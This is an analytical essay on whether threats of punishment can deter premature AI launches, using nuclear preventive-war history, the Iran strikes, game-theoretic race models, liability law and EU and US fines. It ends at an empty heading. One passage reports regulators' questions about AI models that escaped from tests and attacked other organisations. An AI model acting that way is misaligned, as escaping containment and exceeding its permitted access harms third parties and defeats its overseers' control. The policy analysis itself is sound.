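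Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) covers the five years after the Soviet test, when serious people in Washington were still discussing preventive war. The American arsenal was growing fast, but its advantage would not last. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to secure peace, and the government disowned his remarks. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment, but he decided against it. The United States had the fewest bombs when the Soviet programme was most vulnerable, and by the time it had enough to carry out a serious threat, the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

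The United States never gave Stalin an ultimatum, so we can't tell from the American nuclear monopoly whether one would have stopped him from building a bomb. The monopoly is better evidence of how reluctant even a very strong state can be to make such a threat.

### When the threat of attack prevents an arms programme

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models when such a threat works, when it is empty and when it leads to war. One country, the target, can secretly invest in new weapons at a cost of k, and the weapons arrive one period later. If the target invests, the other country, the deterrer, detects the programme with probability p, with no false alarms. The deterrer then either attacks, which stops the programme, or offers a way to divide whatever the two countries are disputing.

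Against a target that it knows to be arming, the deterrer prefers to attack if

δ[w(1) − w(0)] > C

Here w(0) is the share of the disputed goods that the target can secure while unarmed, w(1) is its share once armed, δ is the weight the deterrer puts on the next period, and C is the value that a preventive war would destroy. The deterrer attacks if it would lose more later from the target's arming than the war would destroy now.

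If the deterrer would rather accept the target's weapons than fight a war to prevent them, its threat is empty, and a target that thinks the weapons are worth building will build them. The American nuclear monopoly resembles this case, because a war would have been extremely destructive and the United States might not have won it with the few bombs it had.

If the condition holds, the threat deters the target as long as

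(1 − p)δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k

The left side is the gain from the weapons multiplied by the chance of hiding them until they are ready. If that is no more than their cost, the target does not arm and the deterrer does not attack. When detection is certain, the left side is zero, so war never occurs in this model.

When p is too low, attacking only on evidence would tempt the target to arm, but always attacking would leave the target no reason to arm, which would make the attack pointless. In equilibrium, both sides therefore act unpredictably. The target sometimes arms, and the deterrer sometimes attacks even though it has detected nothing.

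Debs and Monteiro give formulas for how often each of these happens. The table applies them to an invented case in which the weapons would shift 10 points to the target but use up 2 of its own, and a preventive war would destroy 5 points.

| Chance of detecting a programme | Chance that the target arms | Chance of attack when nothing is detected | Chance of war | Share of wars against a target that was not arming |
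|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 75% | 78% | 43% |
| 50% | 67% | 60% | 73% | 27% |
| 70% | 77% | 33% | 69% | 11% |
| 80% or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

As detection improves, the target at first arms more often, because the deterrer attacks less on suspicion alone. War still becomes less likely and mistakes rarer, and once detection reaches 80 percent, the threat deters completely. The jump at 80 percent arises because the model is simple and assumes both sides know all the numbers, so a real threshold is unlikely to be as sharp.

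Mistaken wars also arise differently in this model. The deterrer sees no weapons programme but can't tell whether the rival has none or is hiding one, whereas in the inspection examples an innocent rival suffered because of a false alarm. Debs and Monteiro's main case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States launched partly over weapons programmes that inspectors later established Iraq no longer had.

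In a longer version of the model, the target can try again some number of periods after an attack. This makes a strike with brief effects much harder to justify. If δ is 0.9 and a war destroys 5 points, the weapons must be worth more than about 2.6 points per period to justify a strike that stops the target for one period. The threshold is 0.7 for a strike that stops it for ten periods and 0.5 for one that stops it permanently.

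### How often coercive threats succeed

A punisher that misses the launch has to demand a shutdown instead, which is compellence. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examines more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force. Sechser and Fuhrmann expected nuclear weapons to help little with such demands, because a nuclear state cannot easily use its bombs to seize the thing in dispute, and using them would seriously harm its own interests.

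The authors later expanded this work into a book. The Arms Control Association's review of the book, *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, reports that nuclear states got what they demanded 20 percent of the time and other states 32 percent. Even states with a nuclear monopoly over the target succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for states without nuclear weapons.

These percentages come from few cases. Nuclear states succeeded with only 10 of the 210 threats in the data, which implies that they made about 50, so reclassifying a single crisis would change their success rate by two percentage points. Some classifications are debatable. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, Kyle Beardsley questions the criteria for deciding which state in a crisis was the "challenger", citing the Cuban missile crisis as an example. He also points out that ambitious or endangered states are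 more likely to build nuclear weapons, so nuclear and non-nuclear states may differ in other ways that affect their success.

A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva makes a more basic objection. If strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and targets accept half of the demands from each group, the two groups have the same success rate, but a successful threat gains the strong states three times as much. Matthew Kroenig, also writing on Duck of Minerva, reports that in a different set of crises, the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to prevail.

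In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser think both camps neglect how crises begin. A state that knows it may face a nuclear threat can stay out of the crisis. If it enters anyway, it has already taken the other side's weapons into account, so those weapons don't predict who will give way. In their 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, they report a success rate of 30 percent and expect a large nuclear advantage to help mainly when the threat takes the target by surprise.

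A developer that launched prematurely despite an announced threat would already have taken the punisher's strength into account and decided to go ahead, so repeating the threat afterwards probably would not change its behavior much. We can learn far less from the data about whether the announcement would have deterred other developers, because a successful deterrent threat produces no crisis to count.

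### Which programmes states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do either when the two had a history of violent conflict, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. They estimated the coefficient on violent conflict at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they reran the original code on the original data, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the theory on new cases.

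In their 2009 working paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that neither expected retaliation nor international condemnation deters attackers. States accept serious consequences if they are frightened enough. A threat to stop a dangerous project is therefore more believable than the American record of the 1940s suggests.

But the expected consequences clearly mattered in some of the decisions that Fuhrmann describes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. George W. Bush declined to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because he expected "severe blowback", and Israel bombed it instead. President Kennedy considered using tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs to stop the Chinese programme, but the United States held back, partly because of the military consequences, and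 China tested a bomb in 1964. Part of the disagreement may come from how Fuhrmann and Kreps define a case, since they also count states that planned a raid and then decided against it.

The number of targets also matters. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility, and Israel destroyed each in a single raid. In 1991 American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but missed others, some of which the United States did not know about. The Allies had to repeatedly attack the heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway. A commando raid in 1942 failed, hundreds of bombs in 1943 delayed production by a few months, and saboteurs finally sank the ferry carrying the equipment away.

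Almost all of these attacks were attempts at denial. The closest to punishment came in January 1993, when the United States fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant because Iraq had not fully complied with inspections. Nearly every country attacked had no nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence about attacks on a project in the United States or China.

### Iran since June 2025

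The largest recent case began on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, starting a twelve-day war that the United States joined. Despite years of public threats of attack, Iran had continued to enrich uranium, reaching 60 percent purity, when a bomb needs about 90. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, had seen "no indication" of a systematic effort to build a weapon, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. The threats did not stop Iran from getting close to a bomb, though they may have deterred it from building one.

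Nobody outside Iran knows exactly what the strikes achieved. Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* cites an early American intelligence assessment that they had delayed the programme by "maybe a few months", which President Trump rejected, insisting that they had "obliterated" it. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that the agency behind the assessment had low confidence in it. The CSIS paper used satellite images and found significant damage to key infrastructure, but also possible routes to a secret weapons programme. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said the strikes had set Iran back considerably, but that a country with the necessary knowledge can rebuild.

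The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the heavy fighting wound down in April. In June, Reuters (2026) reported that the IAEA had made no major changes to its assessment of the programme after three months of war. Inspectors had not been able to look, so the lack of major changes doesn't show that the bombing did no damage. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) notes that the agency could no longer report on the size, location or chemical form of Iran's enriched uranium, or the state of its centrifuges.

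Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors worked in Iran almost daily. In November 2026, they still could not locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough in theory for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Weiss's *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear* (2026) reports that Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the first strikes, and that inspectors were due to visit it the day the bombing began. They have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant in September, the same month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council.

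The strikes therefore destroyed equipment, but they also ended most of the outside world's ability to see what remained. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, p fell. In the invented example above, lowering p from 70 to 20 percent raises the share of mistaken wars from 11 to 43 percent. Those numbers don't describe Iran, but a lower p makes a mistaken war more likely, which is worrying for anyone who might have to decide on a third round of attacks.

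Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens it. It was already calling normal inspections "legally untenable" under such threats in February, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Iran has an obvious interest in saying so, but both rounds of attacks did follow critical IAEA findings. Another government could reasonably worry that opening its sites to inspectors would help an attacker choose targets. An AI developer asked to declare its data centres would have the same worry.

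### Speed, visibility and catching up

Delaying a bomb programme by a few months is hardly worth a war if the programme takes years and can start again. In an AI race, the same delay could erase the leader's advantage, but it would be harder to achieve because rivals would have less time to decide whether to act. The United States took years to form a view on a Chinese bomb, whereas a state that feared an intelligence recursion might have only weeks.

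Nuclear material is unusually easy to track while inspectors have access. The IAEA knew Iran's stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. A finished AI model is a set of files, and its developer could hide copies before an attack, so bombing the data centre that trained it might not stop anyone from using it. Switching on a model, unlike testing a nuclear weapon, also leaves no traces in the air beyond the border. The very large training runs that come earlier are much easier to see. On Debs and Monteiro's logic, a threat of attack should deter those runs much better than it deters the secret use of an existing model.

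The Soviet Union was able to catch up partly because owning atomic bombs did little to help the United States build better ones or find Soviet laboratories. The winner of an AI race might be able to use its system to build better systems, find rival projects, and disable them without a war. C would then be small and p close to 1, so the winner could make the threat that the United States never made, and its rivals would have good reason to believe it. A rival with secure nuclear weapons might still be able to raise C.

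The first player to launch would make such a threat against the second, however safe the second player's system was. The threat would protect the first player's monopoly but would not delay the launch that created it. If the first player's AI lead did not grow, that player would be in the position Trachtenberg describes, with a shrinking advantage and a reason to use it before it was gone.

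## Punishing firms that release too early

Threats against early launches should be most likely to work when a government makes them against its own companies, because it has few of the problems the United States had with the Soviet Union. The government is clearly more powerful than the companies and can force them to open their records. There is usually a next release to deter, and most failures leave the company and the courts intact.

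### Teams that copy the winners

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts have modelled this situation with evolutionary game theory. In these models, players in a population try out different strategies and tend to copy the ones that earn most, instead of calculating their best move.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between pairs of development teams. Safe teams pay for precautions in every round. Unsafe teams pay nothing and work s times as fast, but with probability p a disaster wipes out everything they have earned. Each round brings in a little income, and the first team to finish wins a large prize, which the two split if they tie.

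If the prize is much larger than the income earned during the race, only speed and risk matter. The table shows how fast each team earns the prize on average when unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. A safe team that won the whole prize would score 1.

| Chance of disaster | Each of two safe teams | Each of two unsafe teams | Unsafe team against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.35 |
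| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

A safe team that meets an unsafe one gets almost nothing.

At a 10 percent risk, the teams do best if they all skip safety precautions. This holds for risks up to 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent here, a range Han and colleagues call the innovation zone. The compliance zone covers risks above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent, where unsafe teams do so badly that the others stop copying them.

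The dilemma zone lies between the two. There, the teams would all do better if they were all safe, but they end up unsafe. At 60 percent, a team does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. At 75 percent, it does better by cutting corners only if its rival is unsafe, but a team equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival still expects 0.28 from being unsafe and 0.25 from being safe. A regulator could do some good at 75 percent just by convincing each team that the others will be careful.

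In a short race, starting out safe and then copying a rival's last move doesn't help, although such strategies often sustain cooperation in other repeated games. By the time the other team responds, the unsafe team has presumably gained a decisive lead. Adding more teams enlarges the dilemma zone, because it takes only one unsafe team to win the race.

Han and colleagues also let outsiders discover unsafe work, and the team then loses its income for that round. In a short race this changes nothing, even if the team loses its income for every later round too. In their main example, the two teams share an income of 4 per round for at most 100 rounds, or at most 400 in total, while the prize is 10,000. A penalty that takes a team's ordinary income but lets it keep racing is therefore far too small to deter unsafe work.

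In a very long race the prize is too remote to matter much, and safe teams do well without help. Strict monitoring can then do harm by discouraging risks that are worth taking.

### Punishment that slows a team down

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a third kind of team, which works safely and punishes any unsafe rival by slowing it down, but also slows itself in doing so. The table uses the paper's formula for the case where both teams lose the same amount of speed, again with unsafe teams 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and a race of 100 rounds.

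| Share of the unsafe team's speed that punishment removes | Risk of disaster above which punishers do better than unsafe teams |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Half | 67% |
| Three quarters | 56% |
| Nine tenths | 45% |
| All | 33% |

Only a punishment that completely stops the unsafe team covers the whole dilemma zone. This works even though it also stops the punisher, whereas in most models of cooperation punishment has to hurt its target much more than the punisher. In a race, taking the prize away from both teams at least removes the reward for cutting corners.

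A government isn't racing, so it loses no speed by punishing. But in the innovation zone, punishment that slows the punisher a little and its target a lot can leave the population worse off. If punishing takes 0.3 off the punisher's speed and 1 off the unsafe team's, the punisher moves at 0.7 and its target at 0.5. Punishers can then win even when the risk is low, and the population ends up safe when it would have gained more by being fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

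Han and colleagues also study rewards, in which a safe team slows itself down somewhat to speed up another safe team. Teams that give rewards remain rare because they always do worse than safe teams that accept rewards and give none. Rewards usually reduce unsafe work less than punishment does, but they don't suppress useful risk-taking. They therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high.

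### Pledges that carry a penalty

A regulator can rarely tell in advance which zone a technology is in. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) suggests letting the teams choose whether to commit to safety. Before the race, each team may offer to pledge to work safely. If both do, the pledge binds them, and either can be punished for breaking it. A team that refuses to pledge can cut corners without being punished, but teams that wanted a pledge will then cut corners too.

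The first table shows why this works. At a 10 percent risk, two unsafe teams get 0.68 each and two safe teams get 0.50 each, so teams refuse to pledge and nobody punishes them. At 60 percent, a team that refuses ends up in an unsafe race and gets 0.30, whereas it would get 0.50 if both teams pledged and kept their word. In the simulations, most teams in the lower part of the dilemma zone pledge, keep their word and punish teams that break theirs. At high risks, they work safely without a pledge. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

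If the punishment is weak, some teams make the pledge and break it. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheater's public reputation could help. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models that penalty separately, using simulated developers and users. Press coverage can lead these simulated developers to make safer products, but not if the reporting is unreliable or if safety or access to the news costs too much.

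The case for letting teams opt out depends on who suffers from a disaster. In these models, social welfare is the teams' average payoff, and in the main versions a disaster ruins only the team that caused it. Han and colleagues find much the same zones for short races when competitors share the damage, but they don't count harm to anyone else. A release that two companies see as useful innovation could still do the public more harm than good, and those companies would be the most likely to refuse the pledge.

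These results all come from equations and simulations, not from observing firms. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes closest to testing them, with an online experiment involving 338 people. Pairs of participants raced for at least five rounds, choosing in each round between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 1.5 times as long and paid more. A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The chance of this rose with how often the player had chosen the unsafe step, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

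Participants chose the unsafe step about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. The rival's last move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. When the two were level and a player had just been safe, the player's odds of choosing the unsafe step next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe as if the rival had been safe. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect. The loss was also an accident rather than a punishment, and people playing for small sums may behave differently from companies. Still, the results suggest that a regulator might achieve more by catching the first violation quickly than by raising a penalty that is already heavy.

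### Charging for near misses

Liability is another option when the risk of a release is unknown. If developers pay for the harm they cause, a riskier release has a higher expected cost, so the government doesn't need to decide beforehand which releases are too dangerous.

American law does a poor job of punishing firms that release AI systems too early, according to the law professor Gabriel Weil. Under negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that after a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, it would probably ask whether an AI company had done the standard safety tests, but not whether it should have released the system at all. Weil would instead apply strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm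 they cause even if they were careful. Courts already apply this rule to people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

Strict liability still fails for the largest disasters. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and no company could pay for a million deaths. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters of this kind. He proposes making companies pay for the risk of such disasters when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer serious side effects. The court would make the company compensate the patients and pay punitive damages for the much worse harm that a system that manipulates people might have caused.

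Whether this is enough depends on how common near misses are. Suppose a company can pay at most $16 billion, and its release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $16 trillion, one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States. The expected harm is $1.6 billion.

- If near misses are 1,000 times as common as catastrophes, the release has a 10 percent chance of causing one. A $16 billion award then gives an expected penalty of $1.6 billion, which matches the harm.
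- If near misses are only ten times as common, the chance is 0.1 percent and the expected penalty is $16 million, or 1 percent of the harm.

Weil accepts that in the second case liability probably wouldn't deter the worst risks, and that governments might need to approve systems before release, as they do with medicines.

Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. A comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes this and proposes that courts set the highest damages for the kinds of accident that a company can prevent only by also making a catastrophe less likely. A court would need to understand the AI system very well to identify those accidents.

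Liability also punishes failures rather than early launches. Of a launch's four possible outcomes, only a survivable failure makes the company pay. A company that releases an untested system and gets lucky pays nothing, whereas under Tan's strictest rule it would lose its deposit.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil has the better argument when it comes to ordinary releases, because developers know more about their systems than regulators do and liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge. His argument is much weaker when a launch might give a company a decisive advantage, even over its own government.

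### The developer who cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it has. If the company in the example could pay only $1 billion, a 10 percent chance of a near miss would cost it $100 million on average, a sixteenth of what it would cost the richer company. Liability therefore restrains poor developers least. In Polborn's model, where the boldest player sets the pace for everyone, that would be a serious weakness.

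Governments could require developers to buy insurance before a release, so that even a poor company would pay a premium that reflected its risk. But regulators would first have to estimate the most harm each system could do. Weil expects this to require better ways of testing AI models than exist now.

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes making the other leading AI companies pay whatever the company at fault can't. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which regulators might estimate from its computing power and its revenue from AI. Friedman expects the companies to respond by monitoring each other, setting up joint insurance and sharing safety techniques. They could do some of this better than a regulator, because they know what a careless project looks like.

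The extra money would help victims, but it would cover little of the loss from a major catastrophe. Five companies that could each pay $16 billion would together cover 0.5 percent of a $16 trillion loss.

In a disaster that large, the guilty company and its four rivals would all lose everything they could pay. A company that expected a rival to launch anyway would therefore face the same liability whether it launched or waited, so the liability would not affect its choice, just as the catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model. In smaller disasters the guilty company would still pay more than the others, so some deterrence would remain.

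Friedman's plan depends on whether the companies can stop each other, for example by agreeing on common safety standards or reporting a careless rival to the government. If they can only watch, sharing the bill gives them little protection. Computing power and revenue are also poor measures of how careful a company is, so a large company with excellent safety work might pay a bigger share than a small reckless one.

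### Present fines and the size of the prize

The European Union has the largest fines now in force for developers of general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate their models and restrict access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) describes fines of up to 7 percent or €35 million for prohibited practices, which include social scoring and manipulation but not early releases.

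The maximum fine, 3 percent of a year's turnover, is about 11 days' revenue. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, which would put the maximum fine at about $2.1 billion. The same month, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If an early release raised the company's value by more than about 0.15 percent, its owners would come out ahead even if the company were certain to pay the full fine. The fine would hurt more if the company had little cash, but investors who expected the release to bring large profits would probably lend it the money.

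The €15 million minimum matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A new company with a powerful model and few customers might regard it as a minor expense.

Exclusion from the market is a more serious threat than a fine. If a fifth of a company's revenue came from the EU, the revenue lost in a year's exclusion would be nearly seven times the maximum fine. Exclusion would also hurt the company's position in the race, which a punishment has to do, judging by the evolutionary models. But it wouldn't stop the company from using its best system internally.

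Enforcement has only just begun. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations might begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

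Those incidents happened during testing, and the EU's AI law makes exceptions for research. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission might still treat them as a failure to assess risks. Its decision will show whether developers can be fined for launching a model internally.

OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so the Commission also has to consider retaliation by the US government, which a state regulating its own firms would not have to do. Newsit notes that an investigation could increase tensions with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

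American penalties are much smaller. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, mainly for failing to publish safety plans, report incidents or follow the company's own plan. A company with $70 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than eight minutes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's office when she signed it in December 2025.

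At the federal level, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it or punish a company for breaking it. In Han and colleagues' model of pledges, weak punishment allows teams to promise safety and then cut corners.

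## How a threat can speed up the race, and what promises add

A penalty that a company earns back in minutes probably won't change when it launches. A frightening penalty might delay the launch, but it could also speed it up, because winning the race is another way to escape punishment.

### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

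A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 after a disaster. If another team wins and its AI works, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be.) A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But its own AI also becomes more dangerous, which loses it ε/n on average, because it wins one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

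s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More enmity or more teams therefore make a disaster more likely. A larger µ makes it less likely, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1). If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins with a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Being any more careful would tempt the second team to overtake it by taking more risk. In both cases, the safety level is capped at 1. The table gives the results for two teams when µ is 1.

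| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0 |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Halving the enmity helps in every row, and ignorance is always safest. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. In the paper's model, states that learn about each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they are close. A punisher that published everything its spies knew could therefore make some races safer and others more dangerous.

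### Rivals who have fallen behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states learn as they compete. In each period a state can wait or use any version of the technology it knows how to build. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but a state that has only just learned to build it is also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win without any risk.

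Greater hostility between the two states never makes this race safer. Whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one depends on how hostile they are and how capable the laggard (the state behind) is. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. A very hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of winning gambles immediately, and the danger falls if it catches up. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, each attempt the laggard makes with the basic version has an 11 percent chance of disaster while it is behind, but only a 1 percent chance once it has caught up and understands the technology better.

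The leader may hurry too, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. This is much like Tan's saviour premium.

These results imply that a punisher who uses sabotage or export controls to set an equal rival back by a few months may create the kind of laggard that gambles. Doing so will probably also make the rival more hostile. Stafford and colleagues point out that outsiders could reduce the danger by helping such a laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull further ahead. But they think reducing enmity, or using rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides, may be more effective.

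### When a threat acts like enmity

Neither model includes a threat to punish early launches, but one is easy to add to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Without a threat, two teams that don't know anyone's capability each choose a safety level of two thirds when µ = 1 and e = 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 33 percent.

Now suppose each team expects the winner to punish the loser by taking 0.25 from it, however careful the loser has been. Losing to a team whose AI works is then worth 0 instead of 0.25. This has the same effect as raising e to 1, and the chance of disaster rises to 50 percent. The result is the same if an outsider takes 0.25 from both teams whenever the AI works, because success is then worth less and the teams have less reason to avoid a disaster.

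A penalty that falls only on early launchers works very differently. Suppose the winner forfeits a deposit in proportion to the precautions it skipped, losing k(1 − s) whether or not its AI works. The safety level that balances gain and loss is then

s = (µ(1 + k)/n + k)/(e + k)

With k at 0.25, s is 0.875.

| What the teams expect | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No punishment | 33% |
| The loser is punished however careful it was | 50% |
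| Only a winner that skipped precautions is punished | 12.5% |
| Both punishments | 30% |

In the last row, the punisher has the right penalty in place, but almost all of the benefit disappears because the teams also expect the loser to suffer. They could expect this even if the punisher had never threatened the loser. They might suspect the punisher of favouring one of them, or think that its inspectors often accuse the wrong team.

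### Hurrying, hiding and bidding for dominance

A threat can change how a developer launches rather than whether it launches, even if nobody suspects the threat of being too broad. In the examples below, a developer values a working system at 100 and a catastrophe at −100.

A threat of future punishment may push a developer to launch before the punisher is ready. Suppose a launch today would have a 60 percent chance of being safe, worth 20 on average, and a launch after another year of safety work would have an 80 percent chance, worth 60. If the developer doesn't fear being overtaken, it waits. Then a government announces a penalty of 50 for uncertified launches, starting in a year, and the developer expects to fail certification whatever it does. Waiting is now worth 10, so it launches today. Commitment races put the same kind of pressure on both sides to act early. The government could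 prepare its penalties before announcing them, though they would deter nobody until then. It could also offer a certificate on terms that a careful developer can meet, which would restore the reason to wait.

A developer may also hide its work. Suppose the penalty is already in force, and the punisher would detect an open launch 80 percent of the time and a secret one 30 percent of the time. Secrecy then reduces the developer's average penalty by 25 points. It might also mean working without outside reviewers, which could lower the chance of a safe launch from 80 to 70 percent and lose the developer 20 points. The developer still gains 5 points by hiding, and the threat has raised the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 30 percent. Smaller penalties for developers who report their own violations would help, as long as those penalties still discouraged violations.

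The most dangerous response to the threat is to aim for a decisive advantage, because the launcher can't be punished after winning one. Suppose a developer can either wait, which is worth 5, or choose between two kinds of launch.

| | Modest launch | Bid for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive success (worth 100) | 0 | 50% |
| Indecisive success (worth 40) | 90% | 0 |
| Survivable failure (worth 0) | 10% | 20% |
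| Catastrophe (worth −100) | 0 | 30% |
| Value without a threat | 36 | 20 |
| Value with a penalty of 25 when punishable | 11 | 15 |

Without a threat, the developer chooses the modest launch, which can't cause a catastrophe. A penalty of 25 in every punishable outcome makes it choose the bid for dominance instead. The penalty would have to exceed 75 to make waiting the best choice. If the punisher can't impose a penalty that large, it would do better to leave modest launches alone and threaten only bids for dominance, provided it can tell the two apart.

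### Building the power to punish

A cautious developer or government might decide to build the most powerful system itself, keep it from the public, and use it only to deter others from deploying theirs. This approach has some merit, since a player with a very large lead might be able to stop other projects without a war.

However, if a player built the most powerful AI it could, its rivals would have little reason to believe that it meant only to deter them, since a player that wanted to dominate them would also claim that deterrence was its only aim. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that governments frightened by an American lead might attack to prevent it, or develop and deploy their own AI more recklessly to keep up.

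The plan also tends to defeat its own purpose. To disable rival projects with its AI, the leader would have to run a very powerful system internally, which is already a launch. If it did so before the system was safe, it would be doing what it threatened to punish, but if it waited, a less careful rival might launch first.

The plan gets some support from Stafford and colleagues, who find that risk is often lowest when the laggard is too far behind to have much chance of winning. But a leader that starts only slightly ahead would first have to pass through the stage at which its rival is behind, hostile and still able to win. The argument is therefore most convincing for a leader that already has an enormous lead. Others would do better to look for punishments that don't require a more powerful AI, such as withholding chips or closing markets.

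### Why waiting has to be safe

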